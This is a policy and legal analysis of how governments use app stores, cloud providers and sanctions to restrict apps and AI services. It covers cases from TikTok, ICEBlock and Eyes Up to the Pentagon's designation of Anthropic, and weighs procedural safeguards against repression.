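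Supporters of age checks at the app store say one check is harder to evade than hundreds of separate ones. *The Drive For Age Assurance Is Turning App Stores Into Childhood Regulators* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes Sonia Livingstone of the London School of Economics, who thinks platforms are shifting responsibility to avoid liability and inconvenience. Michael Veale of University College London agrees, but adds that leaving each app to run its own checks would be expensive and inconsistent. He also doubts that reviewers can judge safety when Apple's reviewers spend about 13 minutes on each app. Samsung's store staff averaged six minutes, and he says they usually don't open the app.

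The law's weak point for AI apps is the age rating. The Fifth Circuit notes that the developer sets the rating, that the store may rely on it in good faith, and that a developer who consistently applies common industry standards is not liable if it is wrong. A Texan parent might therefore approve a request to install a face-swapping app labelled as suitable for a four-year-old. The law does give parents a chance to refuse an app, but it does nothing about a chatbot that a child opens in a browser.

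### TikTok and the $850 billion penalty

The US law on TikTok is the clearest test of what happens when a government threatens intermediaries with enormous penalties. Congress passed it in April 2024 because it feared that China could use the app's owner, ByteDance, to collect Americans' data or influence what they saw. The law gave ByteDance 270 days to sell TikTok's American business. If it missed the deadline, app stores could not distribute or update the app, and hosting firms could not support it.

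According to the Congressional Research Service's *TikTok Inc. v. Garland*, the attorney general can sue violators in a federal district court for a penalty of up to:

$5,000 × US users who accessed, maintained or updated the app because of the violation

In the Supreme Court's *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), the court put the number of American users at more than 170 million:

$5,000 × 170,000,000 = $850 billion

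That is about nine times Apple's profit in its 2024 financial year. No single store would have owed that much, because the formula counts only the users that store had served after the deadline. But each million users would have added as much as $5 billion to what it owed, far more than it could earn from them.

The Supreme Court upheld the law on 17 January 2025. TikTok went offline late the next day, and Apple and Google removed it from their stores, although nobody had sued them. The service returned almost at once after President-elect Donald Trump promised not to penalise the companies that kept it running, as Wiggin and Dana's *Supreme Court Update* (2025) describes. The hosting firms accepted his promise within hours, but the app stores waited almost four weeks.

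Their caution made sense because the usual time limit for federal civil penalties is five years, so a later president could have sued over downloads made in 2025. On 20 January, Trump told the Justice Department not to enforce the law for 75 days. His order, quoted in MuckRock's *Attorney General Letters Implementing Executive Order 14166*, also required the attorney general to tell each provider in writing that it had broken no law.

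The department wrote to Apple and Google on 30 January, and they replied on 8 and 10 February respectively. On 11 February Bondi, then the attorney general, sent both companies a stronger letter saying the department was "irrevocably relinquishing" any claims over TikTok and ByteDance's other apps for the period up to 5 April (Bondi, 2025). Both stores restored TikTok on 13 February. AppleInsider observes that Apple did so because of this assurance, not because distributing TikTok had become legal. The sequence suggests that a promise not to sue was not enough for the stores and that they wanted the government to give up its claims.

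Later letters went further. In one, the Department of Justice told Google that it had "committed no violation" and could continue to serve TikTok. Lawfare lists ten recipients of such letters, including Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle, the television maker LG and the data-centre company Digital Realty.

The law allowed one extension, and only if ByteDance had a route to a sale, had made significant progress towards it and had binding agreements in place. Trump granted five, according to OPB's *President Trump, Pam Bondi sued over sale of TikTok assets* (2026). The deal closed on 22 January 2026, more than a year after the deadline. Axios' *TikTok divestiture deal closes* (2026) reports that Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and Abu Dhabi's MGX together own 45% of the new American company.

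Whether this satisfies the law is still in dispute. The Department of Justice's *Foreign Adversary Apps* (2025) summarises the law as requiring a sale to end any "operational relationship" between the American business and its former owner. A former ByteDance employee and two software engineers who own shares in TikTok's competitors allege that ByteDance kept the recommendation algorithm, a board seat and the shopping and marketing businesses. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Zhaocheng Tan v. Donald Trump* reports the government's reply that they sued too late and have suffered no injury that a court can remedy. In July 2026 the court left these objections to the judges who will decide the whole case, which was still open in November.

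### Deterrence and the power not to enforce

The penalty worked very well as a deterrent. Apple and Google removed TikTok, one of the world's most popular apps, on time and before anyone had sued them, but undressing apps stayed in the same stores for months until somebody complained. Part of the difference is that the law named TikTok, so the stores had nothing to detect, but the penalty was also large enough that a single mistake could have been ruinous.

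A threat that large also has drawbacks. A company facing it will remove anything doubtful rather than carry on and test the law in court, and only the executive branch can lift the threat. Bondi's first letter covered conduct until 5 April, so Apple and Google needed new assurance for every day after that, and a refusal would have exposed them to billions of dollars in penalties. This gave the government a great deal of leverage, as the companies knew, though there is no public evidence that it used this to demand favours.

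The administration's defence was constitutional. The ABA Journal's *AG Bondi cited this justification for Trump's power to ignore TikTok ban* reports that, according to Bondi, Trump had determined that an abrupt ban would interfere with his duties over national security and foreign affairs. Presidents routinely choose which cases to bring, and a short delay to complete a sale would have been easy to defend. It is much harder to justify declaring that nobody had broken the law and giving up claims on behalf of future governments. Bondi relied on the attorney general's authority to settle litigation, but a settlement normally gives the government something in return. The Center for American Progress' *The TikTok Deal Leaves Many Questions Unanswered* criticises the deal for secrecy and for disregarding the law Congress passed.

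The same law could reach some AI apps. It covers TikTok and ByteDance's other products, including the study helper Gauth, and lets the president designate more apps controlled from China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. The criteria in *15 U.S.C. Chapter 123* (2024) include having more than a million monthly users and letting users see content from other users. A Chinese app for sharing AI videos could qualify, while a chatbot that doesn't show users each other's content might not.

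### Seven safeguards

In 2015, digital-rights groups set out protections against wrongful restrictions in the Manila Principles on Intermediary Liability. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member countries, recommended similar ones in 2018. Applied to AI services, these recommendations amount to seven protections.

A demand should have a published legal basis, so that outsiders can tell whether a law or a private request led to the takedown. It should start with a narrow target, such as one account or storefront, before extending to a whole service. The developer should get notice, and so should users where possible. Written reasons let the developer fix the problem, as DeepSeek partly did in South Korea, or contest the decision.

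With a time limit, the government must justify a restriction again to keep it in place. In an independent review, someone other than the official or company that made the decision examines it. A successful appeal should restore the service. A cloud provider should therefore keep a customer's data during the dispute, because winning in court helps the customer little if its files have been deleted.

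The table scores the laws by what they require in ordinary cases, from the point of view of whoever loses the service or content. A dash means the question hardly applies.

| Law | Legal basis | Narrow target | Notice | Reasons | Time limit | Independent review | Restoration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Partly |
| DSA | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
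| UK Online Safety Act | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Take It Down Act | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |
| California's deepfake law | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | No | Partly | No |
| Texas's app store law | Yes | No | – | – | No | Yes | – |
| TikTok law | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | Partly |

The first column is uniform because all seven entries are public laws. Entries for informal pressure would look very different. A time limit is the safeguard most often missing. British orders must state when they expire, and blocking orders under the DSA last four weeks unless a court extends them, but a model withdrawn under the AI Act could stay withdrawn until someone challenges the decision.

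The Take It Down Act's low score partly reflects a reasonable choice not to require a hearing before removal, since the image would stay online and spread in the meantime. But an appeal afterwards would not slow any removal, and Congress could add one with little burden. A less obvious problem with California's law is that a store that receives a prosecutor's evidence will probably drop the app well before any trial, leaving the developer with no order to appeal. The law could require the supplier to pass the evidence to the developer and allow a few days for a reply, unless the service is plainly built for abuse.

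Notice and prior review are hardest to provide in an emergency. If an AI agent is stealing a payment every two minutes, ten working days for comments would be far too long. The Manila Principles accept review after the event in exceptional cases. An emergency order could, for instance, lapse after 72 hours unless a judge renewed it. That would give the cloud provider time to isolate the agent and the developer a prompt chance to object.

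The TikTok law scores fairly well on the seven safeguards, and TikTok got notice, a hearing and a Supreme Court decision before the ban began. But the safeguards protect people from wrongful restrictions, so none of them covers the government's later decision to exempt companies of its choice. The letters to Apple and Google became public only in July 2025, after requests under the Freedom of Information Act. A law that threatens intermediaries with large penalties could require the government to publish any waiver when it grants it, with reasons and an end date, and could specify who may challenge it.

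## Use of the same levers against dissent and lawful speech

The safeguards in the previous section apply when a government uses a law, but officials can also get a takedown by asking or by threatening the company. US lawyers call this informal pressure "jawboning". Governments have used both orders and informal pressure to make intermediaries withdraw protest maps, election guides and tools for watching the police. Most of the apps below had nothing to do with AI, but a store removes a chatbot the same way. One of the cloud cases involves a leading AI developer.

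### Hong Kong and Russia

During the 2019 protests in Hong Kong, HKmap.live let people mark the positions of police and protesters on a shared map. Apple first rejected the app, then listed it in early October. On 9 October the *People's Daily*, the Chinese Communist Party's newspaper, accused Apple of helping rioters, and Apple removed the app within about a day. Apple said Hong Kong's cybercrime police had told it that people were using the map to ambush officers and commit crimes in areas without police. The developer said there was no evidence of this, and no court had ruled on the app. According to *ICEBlock Removed From the App Store* (Tsai, 2025), the map remained available as a website, and Apple pointed out that iPhone users could still add it to their home screens.

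Russia's demand in 2021 was more openly political. As part of its Smart Voting campaign, opposition leader Alexei Navalny's team had an app that told voters which local candidate had the best chance of beating the ruling party, United Russia. A Moscow court had banned Navalny's organisations as extremist that June, and the communications regulator, Roskomnadzor, told Apple and Google to remove the app. Both companies removed it on 17 September, the first of three days of voting. The New York Times reported that officials had threatened to prosecute named employees in Russia. The Washington Post later reported that agents had gone to the home of Google's most senior executive in Moscow and given her 24 hours to comply or go to prison.

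United Russia won 324 of the 450 seats. The election had so many other problems that nobody can say how much the missing app contributed. But voters lost the easiest way to look up the recommendations just when they needed them. Because a takedown aimed at an election only has to last a few days, an appeal a month later would have been useless.

In July 2024 Roskomnadzor announced that Apple had removed the apps of 25 VPN services from its Russian storefront. Apple told developers that the apps contained content illegal in Russia. By September GreatFire, a group that monitors Apple's storefronts, had found 98 VPN apps missing there, although some developers may have withdrawn their own. Installed copies kept working, but VPNs need regular updates because censors learn to recognise their traffic. Losing a VPN can also mean losing access to ChatGPT, which people in Russia need a VPN to use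 because OpenAI doesn't offer it there.

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, got similar demands from Roskomnadzor that summer. It hid several add-ons for evading censorship, but restored them within days, after their developers and users objected. An organisation could therefore refuse such demands, at least if it had less to lose in Russia.

### Why an intermediary removes too much

The legal scholar Jack Balkin described this kind of control in *Old-School/New-School Speech Regulation* (2014). Old-school regulation punishes speakers or seizes what they have printed, while in new-school regulation the state pressures the companies that carry the speech, such as hosts, search engines and payment firms, or persuades them to cooperate. Balkin compared this to prior restraint, a ban that takes effect before any court has decided whether the speech is unlawful. *Free Speech Is a Triangle*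 (2018) added that speakers now face both state and company power, and may be unable to tell which of them silenced them. The developers of ChatGPT-style apps that Apple removed in China were in that position.

Balkin's account relies on an idea called collateral censorship. When a government makes a company answer for other people's speech, the company bears the penalty for carrying it but gets little of the benefit. A store that considers only its own money will remove an app if:

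chance of a penalty × size of the penalty > what the store earns from the app

Suppose an app earns the store $20,000 a year and the penalty for carrying an unlawful app is $10 million. The store will remove the app if it thinks the chance of a penalty is above 0.2%. If the app is worth another $2 million a year to its users, and the penalty matches the harm an unlawful app would do, someone who also counted the users' benefit would keep the app until the chance reached about 20%. When the chance is between those two figures, the store removes an app that this person would keep.

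A free app with no purchases earns the store almost nothing directly, so even a weak threat may persuade the store to remove it. Popular apps are safer because removing them annoys customers and attracts press coverage. This may partly explain why Apple and Google kept DeepSeek in their German stores, and why Apple negotiated with xAI over Grok while removing dozens of little-known undressing apps. In Moscow, the penalty apparently included prison for employees, which revenue could not offset.

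### ICEBlock

ICEBlock was a free iPhone app that let people report sightings of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) agents and alerted users within about five miles of a sighting. Apple approved it in April 2025, after its developer, Joshua Aaron, addressed some privacy concerns. It became one of the most popular apps in the App Store that summer, after CNN reported on it.

Officials first targeted Aaron himself, but he kept the app running. According to his *Complaint* (2025), Kristi Noem, then homeland security secretary, said the app "looks like obstruction of justice", and Attorney General Pam Bondi warned him to "watch out". Raskin (2026), the senior Democrat on the House Judiciary Committee, wrote to Apple that the Justice Department had also fired Aaron's wife, who had worked there for more than a decade.

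On 24 September 2025 a gunman attacked an ICE building in Dallas, killing two detainees and then himself. On 2 October Bondi said her department had contacted Apple that day "demanding they remove the ICEBlock app", and that Apple had done so. Apple said it had acted on information from law enforcement about safety risks and had removed ICEBlock "and similar apps", according to Bloomberg Government's *Apple Pulls ICE-Tracking Apps on Justice Department's Urging* (2025). There was no court order. ICEBlock had no website or Android version, so Tsai expected the removal to end the service eventually.

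Apple gave a fuller explanation in a letter to Raskin in July 2026, which CNN reported on 29 September. Apple wrote that Bondi had expressed "serious concerns" about the app, and that its own evaluation then confirmed that such apps could accurately reveal the locations of officers and nearby protesters or detainees. *Apple Faces Scrutiny for Removing Apps Alerting Users to ICE Operations* (Alvarado, 2026) reports that Apple called this a "significant risk of harm". Bondi said that Apple complied on the day of the demand. If so, unless officials had raised the matter privately before then, Apple evaluated the apps either within hours or after removing them.

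Raskin challenged Apple's explanation in a reply that week (Mendes, 2026, *Apple faces renewed scrutiny over removal of ICEBlock from the App Store*). He said there was no evidence linking ICEBlock to the Dallas attack, and that nobody needs a special app to find a government building. He pointed out that Apple's store carries navigation apps in which drivers report police locations. He asked for a list of all the apps Apple had removed after the Justice Department contacted it, and for an independent review.

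The House Homeland Security Committee (2025) had told Apple that the gunman used ICEBlock to track agents before the shooting. According to Apple's letter, administration officials made a weaker claim, that he had searched for apps that track ICE. A live map of officers could help someone plan an ambush, so Apple's concern was not absurd, but the Dallas attack is poor evidence for it.

Apple has also given in to Democrats. In 2011 a group of Democratic senators asked it to remove apps that warned drivers about drink-driving checkpoints. Tsai recounts that Apple at first defended the apps as good for public safety, then banned them after senators criticised it at a hearing.

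### When persuasion becomes coercion

Under the First Amendment, American officials may criticise a company and try to persuade it, but they may not threaten it to suppress someone else's speech. The Supreme Court first drew this distinction for intermediaries in *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963). A Rhode Island commission had sent book distributors lists of titles it considered unsuitable for young people, thanked them in advance for their cooperation and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. Police officers then visited to ask what the distributors had done in response. One distributor stopped selling the listed books, and the publishers sued. The commission had no power to ban a book, but the court held that its notices amounted to unconstitutional censorship without a judge's oversight.

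In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the National Rifle Association alleged that Maria Vullo, a New York financial regulator, pressed insurers to stop doing business with it. It also alleged that she offered to be lenient about one insurer's unrelated violations if that insurer cooperated. The Supreme Court unanimously let the case continue. It asked whether someone could reasonably understand the official's conduct, in context, as a threat of government action meant to punish or suppress speech. Courts look at the official's wording and tone, her authority over the company, whether the company took the message as a threat, and whether she mentioned consequences. None of these is decisive alone. In 2025 an appeals court held that Vullo nevertheless did not have to pay damages, because the law had not been clear enough when she acted.

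A plaintiff also has to prove that the pressure caused the removal. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), two states and five social media users accused the Biden administration of pressing platforms to suppress posts on subjects such as Covid-19. The Supreme Court threw out the injunction they had won, without deciding whether the pressure was unlawful, because the plaintiffs had not shown that a particular official caused a particular platform to restrict their posts, or would probably do so again. The platforms had their own reasons for moderating such posts and had begun doing so before many of the contacts with officials.

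*Murthy* gives some legal weight to an intermediary's public explanation. If Apple decided for itself that ICEBlock was dangerous, Aaron will find it harder to blame the government. *Apple says it removed the ICEBlock app over fears of agents' safety* (Sellers, 2026) describes the administration's warnings as only some of the concerns behind Apple's decision. But Bondi publicly took credit for the removal, and Aaron's *Amended Complaint* (2026) begins with her statement. The officials he is suing deny wrongdoing and have asked the court to dismiss the case, which was still pending in mid-November.

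### Eyes Up

A court has ruled on the removal of another app about ICE. Mark Hodges, of Brown County, Indiana, launched Eyes Up in 2025 to archive videos of ICE operations. Hodges says that his company checks the videos users submit before publishing them and that the app doesn't show agents' current locations (Focal News, *Trump administration backs off effort to censor Indiana man's ICE monitoring app*, 2026). Apple removed Eyes Up anyway in October 2025, citing its rule against "defamatory, discriminatory, or mean-spirited content", and rejected Hodges's appeal.

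That month Facebook also disabled "ICE Sightings – Chicagoland", a group run by Kassandra Rosado, and Bondi announced that Facebook had acted after hearing from the Justice Department. In February 2026 the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free-speech organisation, sued in a federal court in Illinois on behalf of Rosado and Hodges's company. The *Rosado v. Bondi Complaint* (2026) relies on *Vullo* and alleges that Bondi and Noem coerced both companies by threatening criminal prosecution.

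Judge Jorge Alonso agreed in April that the officials' "thinly veiled threats" probably violated the First Amendment. Applying the *Vullo* test, he found that people could reasonably understand the government's actions as threatening Facebook and Apple in order to suppress the two plaintiffs' speech. Officials had publicly boasted about getting results from both companies, which is the kind of evidence the plaintiffs in *Murthy* lacked.

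His injunction of 5 May (US District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, *Order Granting Plaintiff's Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, 2026) barred the officials and their staff from taking any action, "formal or informal", to press Apple to suppress Eyes Up, and from threatening Apple for reinstating it. The same terms protected Rosado's group on Facebook. The government's lawyers had seven days to tell the leadership of both departments about the order and to email it to Facebook's owner, Meta, and to every person at Apple whom officials had contacted about removing ICE apps.

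FIRE announced in *VICTORY* on 13 November that the government had agreed the day before to make the injunction permanent. The settlement ended the case and spared Hodges and Rosado what could have been years of appeals.

But the injunction binds only the government, so Apple can still keep the app out of its store. Focal News reported in mid-November that Eyes Up was available on its own website and Google Play, and did not list Apple's store. A trial court's order does not bind other judges, and the May injunction covered only Eyes Up and Rosado's group, so Focal News overstated the settlement's effect when it called it a precedent. A new lawsuit may be needed to stop officials from getting a different app removed.

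Eyes Up is better evidence of excessive removal than ICEBlock. In its letter to Raskin, Apple said the danger was that an app could reveal where officers are. Eyes Up, an archive of checked videos with no live locations, hardly creates that danger, yet Apple removed it within days of removing ICEBlock.

### The prosecutor's email

Sanctions have caused similar problems for cloud companies. In February 2025 President Trump authorised sanctions on officials of the International Criminal Court (ICC) over its investigations of Americans and Israelis, and the US government sanctioned the court's chief prosecutor, Karim Khan. American companies generally can't provide services to a sanctioned person without a licence. In May the Associated Press reported that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email account and that he had switched to Proton Mail, a Swiss service.

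Microsoft said it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the "disconnection" of the sanctioned official, and that it had never stopped or suspended its services to the court itself. The statement is consistent with Khan losing his account, but does not make clear whether Microsoft or the court disconnected him. In October 2025 the German newspaper Handelsblatt reported that the court would replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, which a German state-owned company develops.

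The United States also sanctioned Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the court, in August 2025. He told Le Monde that American companies such as Amazon, Airbnb and PayPal had closed his accounts. Neither man had misused the services he lost. The same sanctions would apply to an AI assistant from an American company.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In early 2026 the Pentagon took action against Anthropic, a leading AI developer, under a power meant to protect military systems. Anthropic would not let the armed forces use its model, Claude, for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use it for any lawful purpose. Its case had some merit, because an army that depends on a supplier's model has reason to worry that the supplier might restrict or change it during an operation.

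On 27 February Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, and that no firm doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Congress wrote the supply-chain laws mainly to counter sabotage and espionage by foreign adversaries.

Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell cloud services to the Pentagon. To keep their military contracts under a literal reading of Hegseth's announcement, they would have had to stop selling Claude to anyone, including hospitals and banks. Amazon and Google would also have had to stop renting Anthropic the computers it relies on. The government would then have taken much of Claude offline without ordering Anthropic to do anything.

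The formal designation in early March was narrower. Anthropic read it as covering only the use of Claude in work on Pentagon contracts, and the three cloud companies said they would continue to offer Claude to their other customers. Even on this reading, a contractor had to keep Claude out of its defence work, which might be awkward if its engineers used Claude to write code.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two separate laws. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco blocked Trump's directive and one of the designations, finding that the government had probably retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it publicly. On 8 April a federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. Together, these interim rulings removed the threat to Anthropic's civilian business but left it shut out of Pentagon contracts.

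### Domestic clouds, stores and chips

Many governments now want to depend less on American intermediaries. The German state of Schleswig-Holstein moved more than 40,000 mailboxes from Microsoft to open-source software in 2025, and in January 2026 France said its civil servants would switch from Teams and Zoom to a French video service by 2027. India has moved about 1.2 million government email accounts to a platform run by the Indian company Zoho. Reuters reported that in 2025 China told state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips and to remove foreign ones from projects in the early stages of construction.

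American cloud companies have tried to keep these customers. Microsoft promised in April 2025 to fight in court any order to suspend its cloud services in Europe. But that June, its legal director in France told the French Senate he could not guarantee that French data would never go to US authorities without France's agreement. Amazon opened a separate European cloud in Germany in January 2026, with its own management and staff in the EU. The separation should make a sudden cut-off harder, but the parent company still has to obey American sanctions.

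A domestic cloud doesn't remove the need for foreign hardware either. Most European and Indian AI data centres run on Nvidia chips, so the US government could limit their growth through export controls. China has gone furthest in replacing Nvidia's chips, but has much less computing power as a result.

A domestic intermediary also answers to its own government. RuStore, a Russian Android app store, launched in 2022 after sanctions had driven several Russian banks' apps out of Apple's and Google's stores. Russia later required phone makers to install it. RuStore protects Russians from losing their banking apps to a decision in Washington. But VK, which runs it, has close ties to the state and is much less able than Apple to refuse a demand from Roskomnadzor. Whether people gain from the change depends on which government is more likely to misuse its power over them.

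### Whether a safety lever becomes a tool of repression

Critics of AI controls often argue that any lever built for safety will eventually be used for repression. Russia's internet blacklist is a good example. A 2012 law created it to protect children from sexual abuse images and from material on drugs and suicide. By February 2014, less than two years later, prosecutors could also have sites that called for unauthorised protests blocked without a court order. In March they used this power against Navalny's blog and several opposition news sites. Internet providers already had a system for carrying out the blocks.

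Britain's largest internet provider, BT, introduced a filter called Cleanfeed in 2004 to block images of child abuse. In 2011 film studios persuaded the High Court to make BT use it against Newzbin2, a piracy site. Cleanfeed had also spread beyond its original purpose, but a judge had heard both sides in public, and the target was a commercial pirate. These two cases suggest that a blocking system is likely to acquire new uses, and that whether it suppresses dissent depends on who can order a block and who can refuse.

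Supporters of AI controls reply that the power already exists. Apple did not need an AI safety law to remove HKmap.live or ICEBlock, because it already decided what people could install on their iPhones. If legislators write no rules for dangerous AI, officials can still make informal demands of Apple. A formal rule could at least require them to put their demands in writing and defend them before a judge. The Eyes Up case supports this reply, since the Constitution gave Hodges a way to stop the pressure, although Apple did not have to restore his app. Judge Lin's injunction also supports it, as does the DeepSeek case in Germany, where Berlin's regulator used a published procedure under which Apple and Google could decline.

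The Russian cases are strong evidence that formal rules alone don't protect dissent. The bans on Navalny's organisations and on VPNs had a basis in Russian law, which made it harder for the companies to refuse to comply. The ICC sanctions also rested on a statute, and no independent court had to approve them before Khan lost his account. Formal rules constrain a government only if someone outside its control can enforce them, preferably before the damage is done. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is evidence both for and against relying on formal rules, because officials stretched a security law but one of the two courts stopped them.

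The reply is also much stronger for existing powers than for new ones. A law on when Amazon should suspend an AI agent that steals payments would add little to what Amazon can already do. A register of everyone who rents AI chips, or a remote off switch inside each chip, would give governments power they do not have now. The history of Russia's blacklist is a good reason to demand more evidence of benefit before building either.

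HKmap.live and ICEBlock are hard to judge because each government gave a safety reason that might have been sincere. Apple's rules against harmful apps were broad enough to allow it to remove both apps. A narrower rule could have required evidence that people had used the app in an attack, or were likely to. Apple would then have had better grounds for keeping ICEBlock and almost no basis for removing Eyes Up.
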